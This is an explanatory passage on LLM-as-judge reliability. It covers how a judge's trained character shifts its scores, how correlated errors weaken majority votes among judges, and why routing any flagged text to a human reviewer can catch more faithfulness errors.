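Training can also change a judge's standards without making it strongly favour similar models. *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, 2026) compared models trained to have different characters. A judge's character affected its scores for identical stories, but judges favoured stories from their own character or model family only slightly. Judges were no better at recognising the character of a story's author when the author came from their own family. Judging stories leaves more room for taste than checking a claim against a source, so a judge's character may matter less for faithfulness.

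### What shared mistakes do to a majority vote

Panels of judges work best when their members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three judges is wrong with probability p, and when one is wrong, another is wrong with probability r. If all three are wrong on a share t of the comparisons, at least two are wrong on a share

3pr − 2t.

If the judges' errors are independent and occur at PRIMEAPE's overall rate of 38%, p and r are both 0.38 and t is 0.38³, or about 0.055. The majority is then wrong 32% of the time, compared with 38% for a single judge.

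But the five best judges had an r of 0.69. Mikhailov and colleagues do not report t for groups of three, so the majority's error rate depends on an assumption. Suppose the three judges always give the same verdict on half of the comparisons and make independent errors on the other half. This reproduces the observed overlap, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.69. Then t is about 0.217, and the majority is wrong 35% of the time. Shared errors halve the benefit of the vote, from six points to three. Other patterns with the same overlap give error rates from 26% to 50%, so a vote could do worse than one judge.

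In PRIMEAPE, a majority vote of the five best judges had an average F1 of 48.9, slightly below the 49.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. A vote of all twelve judges scored 45.7.

A majority vote works especially poorly for errors that most judges miss. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty Python programs from high schools. The models accepted more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. If three judges each catch 25% of errors independently, a majority vote catches only 16%, because at least two must catch the same error.

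Flagging a text whenever at least one of the three judges objects to it would catch 58% of errors. If each judge wrongly flags 4% of correct texts, this rule would wrongly flag about 12%. With the same half-shared pattern as before, it would catch 41% of errors and wrongly flag 8% of correct texts. Judges often miss small errors of faithfulness, so for these errors, having a person check every text that any judge flags is likely to work better than a majority vote.
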